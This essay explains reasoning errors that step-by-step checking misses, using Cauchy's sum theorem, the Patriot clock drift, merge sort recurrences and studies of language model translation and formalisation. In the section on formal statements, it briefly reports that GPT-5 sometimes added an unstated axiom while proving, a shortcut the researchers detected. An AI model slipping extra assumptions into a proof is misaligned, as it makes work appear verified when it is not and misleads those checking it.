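# Reasoning errors that no single step shows

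## How an argument can fail when every step passes

A non-local error is a fault in an argument that a reader does not find by checking one step at a time. Each step looks right given the reasons beside it, but the conclusion is false or unproved. Logicians and mathematicians have long known of such errors. These errors now also matter to AI developers, who often check their models' written reasoning step by step because a long solution is hard to judge all at once.

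An everyday example has four lines. Anna wants a train ticket and a pair of shoes, and she buys what she wants when she has the money.

1. Anna has £40 to spend this week.
2. The ticket costs £35, which £40 covers (line 1), so Anna will have the ticket.
3. The shoes cost £30, which £40 covers (line 1), so Anna will have the shoes.
4. Anna will have the ticket and the shoes (lines 2 and 3).

The two together cost £65, so line 4 is false. But a reader who checks line 2 or line 3 against line 1 finds nothing wrong, and line 4 only joins two claims that the reader has already accepted. Either line 2 or line 3 would be fine without the other, but they are about the same money. Once Anna has paid for the ticket she has £5 left, so line 1 is no longer true when line 3 relies on it.

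### Steps, windows and checks

A *step* is one stated claim in an argument and the reasons given for it. The *window* is the part of the argument a checker looks at when judging a step. For line 3 above, the window was lines 1 and 3. A *step-level check* judges each step within its window and accepts the argument if every step passes. An argument is *locally sound* if the step-level check in use accepts it. A *non-local error* is a fault that makes a locally sound argument fail to establish its conclusion.

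Studies differ in the window of earlier material they use to check a step. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, a step is locally valid if it follows coherently from its immediate preceding context and adds no unsupported observation or invalid inference. Annotators also mark a later step as incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) tested each step of human-written logic exercises against only the premises and earlier steps that its writer had cited. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider window for answers to questions that need several facts, counting a step as sound if the evidence and all the preceding steps support it. Each substantive step is scored 1 or 0 and the scores are multiplied, so one unsound step makes the product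 0.

A checker with access to all the preceding steps could see at line 3 that Anna's money was gone. Her argument is therefore locally sound when each step is checked only against the lines it cites, but may well not be under a wider check.

AI developers commonly use two tools to evaluate individual reasoning steps. A *process reward model* (PRM) is a model trained to score each step of a solution. Developers use the scores to train other models or to choose among their answers. An *error taxonomy* is a fixed list of error types that graders assign to steps. Developers use it to learn which mistakes a model makes and how often. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), for example, has a numbered list that includes formal fallacies and self-contradiction.

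### Why strictly valid steps cannot fail together

This looks paradoxical at first, because logic guarantees that valid steps add up to a valid argument. A step is valid if its claim is true in every possible situation where its reasons are true. Suppose every step of an argument follows validly from the premises and the steps before it, and consider any situation in which all the premises are true. Step 1 is true in that situation because it follows from the premises. Step 2 is true because it follows from the premises and step 1, and so on to the conclusion, however long the argument is. So if the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false.

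The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) proves this for a standard formal language. One of its theorems, the rule of Cut, allows results to be chained. If ψ follows from premises Γ₁, and θ follows from Γ₂ together with ψ, then θ follows from Γ₁ and Γ₂ together. The intermediate result ψ is no longer listed as a premise, but every premise used to derive it still is. The soundness theorem, proved by induction on the number of steps, shows that every argument deducible in the system is valid.

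The proof depends on some conditions that are easy to overlook. The language must stay fixed, and in the encyclopedia's formal language no symbol has more than one role, so a sentence cannot mean one thing in step 3 and another in step 9. Each result must also be kept together with its premises, because for some rules a checker has to look at all of them. Suppose a mathematician writes "let *n* be a natural number", shows that *n* has some property, and concludes that every natural number has it. That step is valid only if no premise still in force assumes anything further about *n*, which a checker cannot tell from the line "*n* has the property" alone.

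If a locally sound argument goes from true premises to a false conclusion, at least one step passed the check without being valid, so "acceptable" must have meant something weaker than "valid."

A strict rewriting of the argument would always turn up a bad step, but which step is bad depends on the rewriting. If we add dates to Anna's plan and she goes to the shoe shop second, line 3 fails, because "Anna has £40 on Monday" does not imply "Anna has £40 when she reaches the shoe shop". If she goes to the shoe shop first, line 2 fails instead. If we read "will have" as "could have", lines 2 and 3 both hold and line 4 fails. The original four lines, which are all the checker had, don't determine which step is bad, so a strict rewriting doesn't show that the error was in one step and a lax checker missed it.

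Checkers of ordinary prose also can't simply insist on strict validity. Ansari and Liza had a language model translate the steps of their exercises into formal logic and ran a solver on 1,305 of them. In 230 cases the claim did not follow from the support its writer had cited, but 191 of those claims did follow once the solver had all the premises of the original problem. For instance, one writer concluded that some German politician had sat in both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag, citing the premise that Heinrich Schmidt had sat in both but not the premise that he was a German politician. Ansari and Liza traced 21 of the other 39 failures to a human reasoning error and the rest to faults in the translation or the dataset. A checker who rejected all 230 steps would mostly be rejecting careless citation, which leaves gaps that human readers fill without noticing.

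### Four ways to be acceptable without being valid

A step may be only probably or approximately true. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates this with the lottery paradox. In a lottery with a million tickets, the claim that a given ticket won't win is very likely to be true. Together, the claims about all million tickets entail that no ticket will win, which is almost certainly false.

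Edgington also gives an exact limit on how fast confidence can fall. Call the uncertainty of a claim one minus its probability. Then if premises A₁ to Aₙ entail a conclusion C,

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + … + u(Aₙ).

Matches in a box illustrate the main idea of the proof. If two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, lie lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1, they must overlap by at least 0.7. Similarly, two claims with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 are both true with probability at least 0.7, so the uncertainty of the pair, the probability that at least one is false, is at most 0.1 + 0.2. Two premises that are each 99% probable therefore leave a validly drawn conclusion at least 98% probable. But if one of a million equally likely tickets must win, the premise that a given ticket will lose has an uncertainty of one in a million. Across all million premises the uncertainties add up to 1, so the limit no longer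 guarantees the conclusion any probability above zero. Approximation errors can add up in the same way. Ten boards laid end to end, each 3 mm over its nominal metre, make a shelf 3 cm too long.

Other steps are valid under one reading of a term and invalid under another. "The dentist is free on Tuesday. Whatever is free costs nothing. So the dentist costs nothing on Tuesday." Both premises can be true if "free" means "available" in the first and "without charge" in the second, but the conclusion follows only if the word has the same meaning in both, and no single meaning makes both premises true. A sentence can also be ambiguous because of its grammar, even when none of its words are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy". If Joe is crazy and John is a bachelor, the sentence is true when read as "(John is married and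 Mary is single) or Joe is crazy", but false when read as "John is married and (Mary is single or Joe is crazy)". A later step that concludes "so John is married" is valid only on the second reading. In formal logic, parentheses remove this ambiguity.

Anna's plan shows a step that *rests on a condition that no longer holds*. Lincoln's *Linear Logic* (1992) gives a similar example with a vending machine, where one dollar buys a pack of Marlboros and one dollar buys a pack of Camels. In classical logic, it follows that one dollar buys both, because propositions stand for unchanging facts and can be used any number of times. Linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, treats propositions as resources. It has one "and" for "I have both" and another for "I have a choice", and a premise needs a special mark to be freely reusable. Under those rules, Anna's £40 gives her a choice between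 the ticket and the shoes, and the inference that she can buy both is invalid. A formal system can therefore catch this kind of error, provided that whoever formalises the argument notices that the premise gets used up. This is easy to notice with money, but harder when the premise describes an object that a later step in the argument alters.

An argument can also *leave out something the conclusion needs*. Chu and colleagues give the example of a model, Qwen3-8B, that was asked which film's director was born first, "Please Give" or "Moonstruck". It reasoned in five steps: Norman Jewison directed "Moonstruck"; Jewison was born in 1926; Nicole Holofcener directed "Please Give"; Holofcener was born in 1960; Jewison was born before Holofcener. The evidence supports all five steps, but the model answered "Please Give". None of the steps goes from the older director to a film title, so checking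 them finds no error. Chu and colleagues treat the submitted answer as separate from the steps; if they had counted it as a sixth step, it would have failed the check.

Human-written derivations can also fall short of the required conclusion even when every checked step passes. Ansari and Liza found this in 11 of the 386 complete derivations they examined. Some of the 11 may be artefacts, because about a tenth of all the steps had no usable translation into logic, so the solver did not check them.

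### Spread errors and hidden errors

A *spread error* is a non-local error that lies in the relation between steps, so no single step is at fault. Anna's plan contains one, and so does the joiner's shelf, where every board is within tolerance. The checker won't find the error by rereading line 3 of Anna's plan more carefully in the same window. A wider window would help, as would bookkeeping that carries the missing information into the narrow one.

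*Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Research system that writes long mathematical proofs in sections. A local reviewer, itself a language model, gets one section, that section's assigned task and the finished sections it depends on. A global verifier then gets the original problem and the whole document. According to the paper, the second reading is there because individually plausible sections can fail as a proof. One section may use another under the wrong assumptions, notation or definitions may shift, a case may be missing, or the final conclusion may not be the one the problem requires.

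A *hidden error* sits in a particular step, but nobody involved can locate it with a reasonable amount of work. For example, the French scholar Marin Mersenne claimed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime. According to PrimePages' *193707721*, Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it was not, without finding its factors. A defender of Mersenne could go through every prime up to the square root of the number, which is about 12 billion, and write a line for each, such as "3 does not divide it". The list would have more than 500 million lines, and exactly one would be false. A reader who judged each line by its plausibility would accept nearly all of them, since a large prime picked at random hardly ever divides a given number. After 1876 a reader could know that the list contained a false line and still have no practical way to find it. In 1903, at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, F. N. Cole multiplied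 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got 2⁶⁷ − 1, which showed that the false line was the one for 193,707,721.

Seeing more of that list at once would not have helped, because the checker cannot tell from the other lines which one is false. The checker needs either to work harder on the individual steps or to test the conclusion separately, as Lucas did. Whether a flaw can be found with reasonable effort also depends on who is checking, and when. A computer today finds Cole's smaller factor in seconds, but in the long arguments that researchers call obfuscated, neither of two opposed debaters can find the flaw.

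The lottery argument has features of both kinds. The draw will show that one premise is false, but nobody can tell which one beforehand. The reasoning is already bad before the draw, whichever ticket wins, because every premise is slightly doubtful and the argument ignores how those doubts add up.

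## Cauchy's theorem on sums of continuous functions: a quantifier that changes place

In 1821 the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy published *Cours d'Analyse*, a textbook intended to make calculus rigorous. It gives a short proof of a theorem that most mathematicians now regard as false. Each line of the proof is true for some whole number n, but the conclusion follows only if a single n makes every line true, and sometimes no such n exists.

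The theorem is about sums of infinitely many functions. A function is continuous at a point if its value changes only slightly when the input moves slightly, so its graph has no jump there. A series u₀(x) + u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … converges at x if its running totals approach some number s(x). In *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms*, Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues (2017) give a translation of Cauchy's claim that if every term is continuous near a point where the series converges, then the sum s is continuous near that point too. The claim seems plausible because any finite sum of continuous functions is continuous.

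### The proof, line by line

Write sₙ(x) for the sum of the first n terms and rₙ(x) for the remainder, everything after them, so that s = sₙ + rₙ. Now move from a point x₀ to a nearby point x₀ + α. Cauchy split the change in s into two parts:

s(x₀ + α) − s(x₀) = [sₙ(x₀ + α) − sₙ(x₀)] + [rₙ(x₀ + α) − rₙ(x₀)]

Cauchy himself wrote of infinitely small changes. In the language that later mathematicians adopted, someone names a tolerance ε > 0, and the prover has to find a distance δ such that s changes by less than ε whenever α is smaller than δ in size. The proof then goes like this:

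1. The series converges at x₀, so |rₙ(x₀)| < ε/3 if n is large enough.
2. The partial sum sₙ is a finite sum of continuous functions, so |sₙ(x₀ + α) − sₙ(x₀)| < ε/3 if α is small enough.
3. The series converges at x₀ + α as well, so |rₙ(x₀ + α)| < ε/3 if n is large enough.
4. The change in s is at most the total of these three amounts, which is less than ε. So s is continuous at x₀.

Lines 1, 2 and 3 all follow from the assumptions. But how large n must be in line 3 depends on α, and how small α must be in line 2 depends on n. Suppose the prover picks an n that satisfies line 1, finds the δ that line 2 allows for that n, and picks an α below δ. Line 3 may now require a larger n. That changes the partial sum, so line 2 may require a smaller α, and at the new point line 3 may require a larger n again. The assumptions don't guarantee that this process stops. Line 4 needs a single n that works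 at x₀ and at every point within δ of it.

### A counterexample with numbers

The functions x, x², x³ and so on, for x between 0 and 1, are the partial sums of the series x + (x² − x) + (x³ − x²) + …, in which every term is continuous. The powers of x tend to 0 when x is less than 1, but they all equal 1 when x is 1. So the series converges everywhere on the interval, but its sum is 0 for x less than 1 and jumps to 1 at x = 1.

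For x below 1, the remainder has size xⁿ. It falls below 0.01 only when n is at least 44 at x = 0.9, at least 459 at x = 0.99 and at least 4,603 at x = 0.999. Each extra 9 in x multiplies the required n by about ten. No single n is large enough for every x below 1, because xⁿ is about 0.37 at x = 1 − 1/n when n is large.

The proof fails at x₀ = 1. Suppose the tolerance is 0.03, so that each of the three amounts may be up to 0.01, and compare x₀ = 1 with the point 0.99. Line 1 is no trouble, since the remainder at 1 is zero for every n. The other two lines compete:

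| n | Change in the partial sum | Change in the remainder | Change in s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.99 | −1 |
| 69 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1 |
| 459 | −0.99 | −0.01 | −1 |

Increasing n only moves the jump from the remainder to the partial sum. If the prover instead keeps n = 459 and moves x closer to 1, x must be within about 0.00002 of 1 for the partial sum to change by less than 0.01. But at x = 0.99998, line 3 requires an n of about 230,000.

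### The two orders of the quantifiers

Cauchy's assumption, read in the modern way, is *pointwise convergence*:

∀ε > 0 ∀x ∃N ∀n > N: |rₙ(x)| < ε

For every tolerance and every x there is an N beyond which the remainder at x stays within the tolerance. The proof needs *uniform convergence*:

∀ε > 0 ∃N ∀x ∀n > N: |rₙ(x)| < ε

Here "there is an N" comes before "for every x", so the same N has to work for every x. Uniform convergence implies pointwise convergence, but the powers of x show that the reverse is false. Logicians call the invalid inference a *quantifier shift*. Every lock in a building may have a key that opens it, even if no single key opens them all. A prover makes the same error by treating a constant as fixed when it grows at each step of an induction. A verifier makes a related error by accepting a claim about all points that the writer has proved at only one.

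The order of quantifiers matters only where "for every" and "there is" alternate, and people can easily get this wrong even when describing the error. The historian Judith Grabiner wrote in 1983 that Cauchy had not distinguished "for any epsilon and for all x" from "for any x, given any epsilon". As Bascelli and colleagues point out, both phrases use only quantifiers that mean "for every", so they are logically equivalent.

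Uniform convergence repairs the proof because it lets the prover choose n before δ. A single n brings the remainder below ε/3 at x₀ and at all the nearby points. The continuity of that one partial sum then gives δ, and no later step requires a larger n. The historian Ivor Grattan-Guinness located the repair at this point, where Cauchy had written that the change in the remainder "becomes insensible at the same time" as the remainder at x₀.

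The proof also works if we instead assume that the partial sums are *equicontinuous* at x₀, meaning that one δ works for all of them. The prover can then choose δ first and, for each α, take n as large as lines 1 and 3 require. Abraham Robinson, the logician who gave infinitesimals a rigorous basis in the 1960s, considered both repairs for the 1821 theorem.

Uniform convergence strengthens line 3 and equicontinuity strengthens line 2, so the proof alone doesn't determine which line is at fault. This makes the mistake a spread error, like the one in Anna's shopping plan. A checker who looks only at line 3 and the reason given for it, convergence at x₀ + α, has no ground for rejecting the line. Writing n(α) in line 3 and δ(n) in line 2 would show what each choice depends on and make clear that line 4 adds bounds that may belong to different values of n.

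### Abel's exception and the search for the missing condition

In 1826 the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel observed that the theorem seemed to "suffer exceptions", as *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) recounts. His example was a series of sines. A close relative, which Cauchy later discussed, is

sin x + ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x + …

Every term of the series is continuous. At x = 0 every term is 0, so the sum is 0. For x between 0 and 2π the sum is (π − x)/2. The sum is therefore close to π/2 just to the right of zero, but it is close to −π/2 just to the left, so it jumps by π. Joseph Fourier knew of series like this before Abel, according to *Cauchy sum theorem*, an entry in the online mathematics wiki nLab. Testing the theorem against known series would therefore have exposed the problem, which someone rereading the proof might have missed.

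Abel's example showed that the theorem failed, but not what the proof lacked. Christoph Gudermann used the phrase "convergence in a uniform way" in an 1838 paper and thought it remarkable when a series converged like this, but he didn't formally define the property or use it in any of his proofs. Karl Weierstrass attended Gudermann's lectures in 1839–40 and used the term "uniformly convergent" in an 1841 paper, which was not published until 1894.

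George Gabriel Stokes and Philipp Ludwig von Seidel independently reached ideas similar to uniform convergence in the late 1840s by asking how a series behaves near a jump in its sum. They found that it converges arbitrarily slowly as x approaches the jump. The powers of x show the same slowing as x approaches 1: xⁿ first falls below 0.01 at n = 44 when x = 0.9, at n = 459 when x = 0.99, and at n = 4,603 when x = 0.999. G. H. Hardy later compared Stokes's and Seidel's work with Weierstrass's and judged that Weierstrass had been first and that only he had fully realised how important the idea was. Under the influence of Weierstrass and Bernhard Riemann, mathematicians studied uniform convergence intensively in the later nineteenth century.

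### The reply from infinitesimals

Some historians think that this account judges Cauchy by a definition he didn't use. He returned to the theorem in 1853 and added the word "always" ("toujours") to its assumption. The sum of the terms from uₙ up to any later term must now always become infinitely small when n is infinitely large. He then tested the sine series at x = 1/n, with n very large. There the remainder is the sum of sin(k/n)/k over all k greater than n. Each term is roughly the area of a strip of width 1/n under the curve sin(t)/t, so the remainder is close to the area under the curve from t = 1 onwards, which Cauchy gave as 0.6244. The remainder is therefore not infinitely small, so the series doesn't meet the assumption and is no exception to the theorem.

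The 1821 theorem already required convergence at every ordinary real number near the point, so the word "always" seems to add nothing if x ranges only over those numbers. Bascelli and colleagues argue that it extends the range of x to include infinitely small values, such as 1/n for an infinite n. In Robinson's theory, which makes this idea exact, a sequence of functions fₙ converges uniformly to f if and only if fₙ(p) is infinitely close to f(p) for every infinite n and every point p, including points that differ from a real number by an infinitesimal. This definition has no "there is" that could change place. The powers of x meet the condition at every real point, because xⁿ is infinitely small for any real x below 1 when n is infinite, but they fail it at x = 1 − 1/n, where xⁿ is about 0.37. *Ten Misconceptions from the History of Analysis and Their Debunking* (2012) makes the same case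 by counting variables: the modern definition needs both x and n, whereas Cauchy used only x but let it range over more points.

Even on this reading, the proof needs a single n for which both the remainders and the change in the partial sum are infinitely small. The remainders are infinitely small when n is infinite. The change in the partial sum is infinitely small when n is finite, since a finite sum of continuous functions is continuous, but an infinite n needs a further argument. Robinson's theory provides one, because in it a change that is infinitely small for every finite n is also infinitely small for some infinite n. Robinson also found a related principle in a work Cauchy published in 1829, so attributing the idea to Cauchy isn't far-fetched.

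It is less clear whether this rescues the 1821 theorem. Robinson took the 1821 assumption to cover only ordinary points, which makes that version incorrect as stated, but he took the 1853 version to be correct. Katz and Katz (2011), in *Cauchy's continuum*, note that Cauchy said in 1853 that it was easy to see how to modify the statement to leave no exceptions. That looks like a concession about the old wording, though they leave open whether "always" changed the assumption or clarified it. The historian Enrico Giusti made sense of the 1853 theorem without infinitesimals by taking "always" to mean that one n is large enough for every x, which also makes the theorem correct.

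In a footnote of 1846, Cauchy's contemporary Emanuel Björling, a Swedish mathematician, distinguished convergence "for every given value of x" from convergence "for all values of x", where the second phrase also covered values that vary with n. According to Katz and Katz, he used the distinction in 1853 to reject a supposed counterexample that F. Arndt had published the year before. Two checkers who disagree about what "all values" includes will reach different verdicts on line 3 of the proof, even if both reason correctly.

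### How language models handle scope

Language models also have trouble with what "every" covers. In mathematics, this often depends on the noun that follows. A vector space is a collection of things that can be added together and multiplied by numbers, where the numbers form a *field*, a system that allows division by anything except zero. A module is defined the same way, except that the numbers need not form a field. Every vector space has a basis, a set of building blocks from which each element can be built in exactly one way. Replacing "vector space" with "module" makes that statement false. The numbers 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0, form a module over the integers that has no basis, because adding any even number of 1s gives 0, so 0 can be built in more than one way.

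Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Without Morphisms*, asked seven models from four families to make translations like this one. The main comparison used 45 statements, each with one version in a specific field and one in a more general field. The paired fields were vector spaces and modules, probability and measure theory, and set theory and category theory. The models translated in both directions. Other language models then judged separately whether each translation was true, whether it agreed with the original about the objects that both covered, and whether it covered more or fewer objects. When the researchers changed the scope of 28 statements by deleting the limiting condition, a judge detected all 28 changes and flagged none of 28 unaltered translations.

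Translating into the more general field widened the scope in 60.6% of cases and never narrowed it. Translating in the other direction narrowed it in 28.3% of cases and widened it in 0.3%. Claude Opus 5 widened the scope least often, but still did so in 46.7% of its translations into the more general field. On a separate set of 25 statements by human mathematicians, its widening rate was 92%.

Wang and colleagues also sorted 45 statements by what would happen if the limiting condition were removed. Claude Opus 5 kept the scope in 6 of the 12 cases where the statement would have become false, 1 of the 4 where it would have become ill-formed, 1 of the 8 where it would have stayed true but been about other objects, and none of the 21 where nothing depended on the condition. The researchers infer that a model best preserves scope when a truth check would catch its loss.

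The groups are small, however, and two independent annotations disagreed about which group a third of the items belonged to. The researchers stand by the order of the groups rather than the exact rates. A pair of examples also suggests that the model wasn't checking truth at all. It translated two theorems about vector spaces into statements about modules by making the same substitutions of nouns and symbols. One became false because it implied that the even numbers have a complement within the integers. The other, about maps that have the same effect whether applied once or twice, happens to hold for every module.

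Step-level checks are especially likely to miss the error when a statement is widened but remains true. A checker who judges the wider claim by itself will correctly find it true, but the argument doesn't establish it because the reasons given cover only the original objects.

Judges classified the 466 failures in a separate pool of 1,188 translations by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 2.8% of the failures, or about 13, had an inverted or weakened quantifier, which is the kind of error Cauchy made. A generalised conclusion appeared in 25.8%. Another 4.7% showed *referent drift*, in which the translation ends up denoting a different object. For example, one chain of translations between geometry and algebra correctly turned a space into its ring of polynomials, but the translation back gave "the ring of polynomial functions on affine n-space", which is still a ring, though described in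 geometric vocabulary. All 22 cases of referent drift came from this pair of fields.

The judges caught all 14 quantifier changes that the researchers planted as a test, so careless judging probably doesn't explain the low figure for quantifiers. But the figure comes from translations of single statements. The originals averaged 129 characters, which leaves little room for nested quantifiers, so the figure is weak evidence about proofs that run for pages. The study also covers only general-purpose models and only six pairs of fields across its main and human-written sets.

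Prompting helped only in part. When Wang and colleagues told Claude Opus 5 to state every condition the translation needed, it included the limiting condition in 33 of 37 translations into the general field, up from 8. But it also included the condition more often in the other direction, where the condition was redundant (25 of 37, up from 19).

### A misplaced quantifier in a formal statement

Translating a statement into a formal language forces the writer to put each quantifier somewhere, but not in the right place. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *FormalMATH*, a benchmark of problems written for the proof assistant Lean, give the example of a theorem of Euler's. A prime p can be written as x² + 3y² with whole numbers x and y if and only if p is 3 or leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. The correct form is

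(∃x, y: p = x² + 3y²) ↔ (p = 3 or p ≡ 1 mod 3)

The model's version let the quantifier govern the whole equivalence:

∃x, y: (p = x² + 3y² ↔ (p = 3 or p ≡ 1 mod 3))

For p = 5, the right-hand side is false, so the second version requires only some x and y for which x² + 3y² is not 5, such as x = y = 0. It is therefore true for p = 5 whether or not 5 can be written in the required form. For p = 7, the right-hand side is true, so the second version still requires x and y for which x² + 3y² = 7, such as x = 2 and y = 1. The second version omits half of Euler's theorem, but it is true, and someone could prove it in Lean without any error.

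Lean's compiler catches few mistakes of this sort. In Yu and colleagues' work, 92.4% of the machine translations compiled, but only 32.7% also passed a check of their meaning. In that check, several language models translated them back into English and all had to agree that the meaning was the same. The check no doubt rejected some good translations too. Human experts at the level of olympiad medallists then rejected more than a quarter of the statements that reached them.

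Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, list "wrong quantifier" and "wrong scope" as separate errors. Their example of wrong scope is (∀x, P) → Q in place of ∀x, (P → Q). If P means that guest x has left and Q means that the caretaker locks up, then in the first version the caretaker locks up once every guest has left, and in the second once any one guest has left. They gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and, in one arrangement, separated the translation from the proof. GPT-5 sometimes added an axiom while proving, which the researchers detected by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 instead mistranslated premises at the outset, and the comparison did not reveal these errors because its later work was consistent with the mistranslations.

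## Rounding, constants and probabilities: small errors that add up

In the last line of Cauchy's proof, three errors of at most ε/3 add up to at most ε. Adding a few errors like this is harmless if the writer allows for them in advance. *Drift* is the growth of small, individually tolerable errors over many steps. A check that tests only whether each step's own error is small will accept an argument whose total error is far too large. The error may be in a measured quantity, in a constant that the notation hides, or in the chance that a claim is false.

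### The clock in the Patriot battery

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot battery, a unit that shoots down aircraft and missiles, was guarding the Dhahran air base but never engaged the Scud. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office, which investigated for Congress, traced the failure to a conversion of units.

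When the battery's radar detected something that might be a Scud, the computer used the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The radar then processed signals only from the range gate, an area around the predicted position. If the prediction was far enough off, the Scud was outside the gate and the system lost it.

The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To predict a position, the computer had to convert that count into a real number, and its registers held only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no finite binary expansion, just as one third has no finite decimal expansion, so the computer cut it short. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 0.000000095 seconds per tick, or roughly one part in a million. The losses all went in the same direction, so they added up over the 3.6 million ticks in 100 hours.

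| Hours of continuous running | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours.

The shortened value of one tenth was not clearly a faulty step, since every finite register has to round somewhere. It would have been accurate enough for the use that the Patriot's designers had in mind, which was a few hours at one site against aircraft flying at up to about Mach 2. In the Gulf, the batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced Scuds flying at about Mach 5. According to GAO, the shift is proportional to both the target's speed and the running time, so how much rounding error was tolerable depended on facts that nobody could learn from the conversion alone.

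### A constant that rises by one per level

Computer scientists usually describe a program's running time by how it grows and ignore constant factors. A running time T(n) is O(n) if there is a fixed number c such that T(n) ≤ cn for all large n. The sorting method called merge sort splits a list of n items into two halves, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the results. If merging takes n operations, the total is

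T(n) = 2T(n/2) + n.

Petrick (2026), in *Lecture 2 Solving Recurrences*, warns students about a false proof that this T(n) is O(n). Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Suppose T(k) ≤ ck for every k smaller than n.
2. Then T(n) = 2T(n/2) + n ≤ 2c(n/2) + n.
3. The right-hand side equals (c + 1)n.
4. Since c + 1 is a constant, T(n) is O(n).

The algebra in lines 2 and 3 is correct. Line 4 relies on a sound rule, that the sum of two O(n) quantities is itself O(n), and people use O-notation precisely so that they needn't track which constant they have. But the constant that comes out of one level goes into the next, where it rises again. With T(1) = 1 the values are:

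| n | T(n) | T(n)/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 3 |
| 8 | 32 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 11,264 | 11 |

Going from 1 to 1,024 takes ten doublings, so the constant rises from 1 to 11, and T(1,024) = 1,024 × 11 = 11,264. For a list of about a million items (2²⁰), the constant is 21. In general, T(n) = n(1 + log₂ n), which outgrows every fixed multiple of n.

Applying the rule in line 4 over a fixed number of levels is harmless. Ten applications, for example, add only 10 to the constant. In merge sort, though, the number of levels grows with n, so no single constant works for all levels, even though each level has one that works for it. This error is similar to Cauchy's quantifier shift.

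Teachers disagree about where the proof breaks. An answer in Computer Science Stack Exchange's *Error in the use of asymptotic notation* (2012) places the error in the induction hypothesis, which in that version is "T(k) = O(k) for k < n". It calls this hypothesis meaningless because O-notation describes what happens for all large k. Vigneron (2020), in *Notes on Lecture 7*, instead says that the errors accumulate over the levels of recursion. Both lead to much the same advice, which is to choose a constant and stick to it. Vigneron tells students to write out every constant during an induction and to use O-notation only to state the final result.

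Following this advice confines the error to one step. The writer now has to derive T(n) ≤ cn with the same c as in line 1, but line 3 gives (c + 1)n, which is clearly larger than cn.

### Two hundred steps at 99.5 per cent

Suppose each of the 200 steps in an argument is 99.5% likely to be right. If errors in different steps are independent, the probability that all 200 are right is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. The probability that every step so far is right is about 90% after 20 steps and 61% after 100.

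The *union bound* avoids the strong assumption that errors are independent. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The sum may be too high because it counts any overlap more than once. For 20 steps with a 0.5% chance of error each, the bound is 10%, close to the 9.5% for independent errors. For 200 steps it is 100%, which is useless because no probability can be higher.

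The probability of an error can be as high as the bound allows. Imagine 200 versions of a 200-step argument, each with exactly one error, in a different step each time. If somebody picks a version at random, any given step is 99.5% likely to be right, but the argument is certain to be wrong. At the other extreme, all the steps might depend on one reading of the question, so that they are right or wrong together and the whole argument is 99.5% likely to be right. The argument's chance of being right can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 99.5%, depending on how often the errors occur together.

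The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of its premises' uncertainties. The philosopher Ernest Adams built a logic of uncertain premises on this theorem, which Edgington illustrates with matches in a box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the first proof to Suppes in 1966. The theorem follows from the union bound, because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. It also covers doubtful steps if we add "if these reasons hold, so does this claim" as a premise for each one.

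In general nobody can improve on the limit. If the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them, some assignment of probabilities makes the conclusion exactly as uncertain as the sum. But redundant premises lower it. Take four premises: the shop is open, Ben has cash, Ben has a card, and it is raining. Together they entail that the shop is open and Ben has cash or a card. Let their uncertainties be 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, figures from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The plain sum is 9/11. The rain has nothing to do with the conclusion, and leaving it out brings the limit down to 5/11. Ben also needs only one way to pay. Adams's refined theorem therefore gives the cash and the card a weight of one half each, and the limit becomes

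1/11 + ½ × 2/11 + ½ × 2/11 = 3/11.

A direct count gives the same result. The conclusion is false only if the shop is closed (1/11) or Ben has neither cash nor card (at most 2/11). In a long proof, deriving a doubtful intermediate result by a second method helps in the same way.

### The preface paradox and Hume's merchants

In the preface to a 1952 textbook on the foundations of mathematics, Raymond Wilder apologised for the errors in the text. D. C. Makinson turned this apology into a paradox in 1965. Wilder rationally believed each assertion in his book, but also rationally believed that at least one was false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, the book's 1982 reprint has three pages of errata.

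If a book makes 1,000 independent claims and each is 99.9% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is again about 37%. The paradox arises only if we accept a principle of *agglomeration*, under which someone who rationally believes p and rationally believes q may rationally believe "p and q". By applying this principle repeatedly, Wilder may rationally believe that his book contains no errors. A step-level check relies on a similar principle when it accepts an argument because every step passed.

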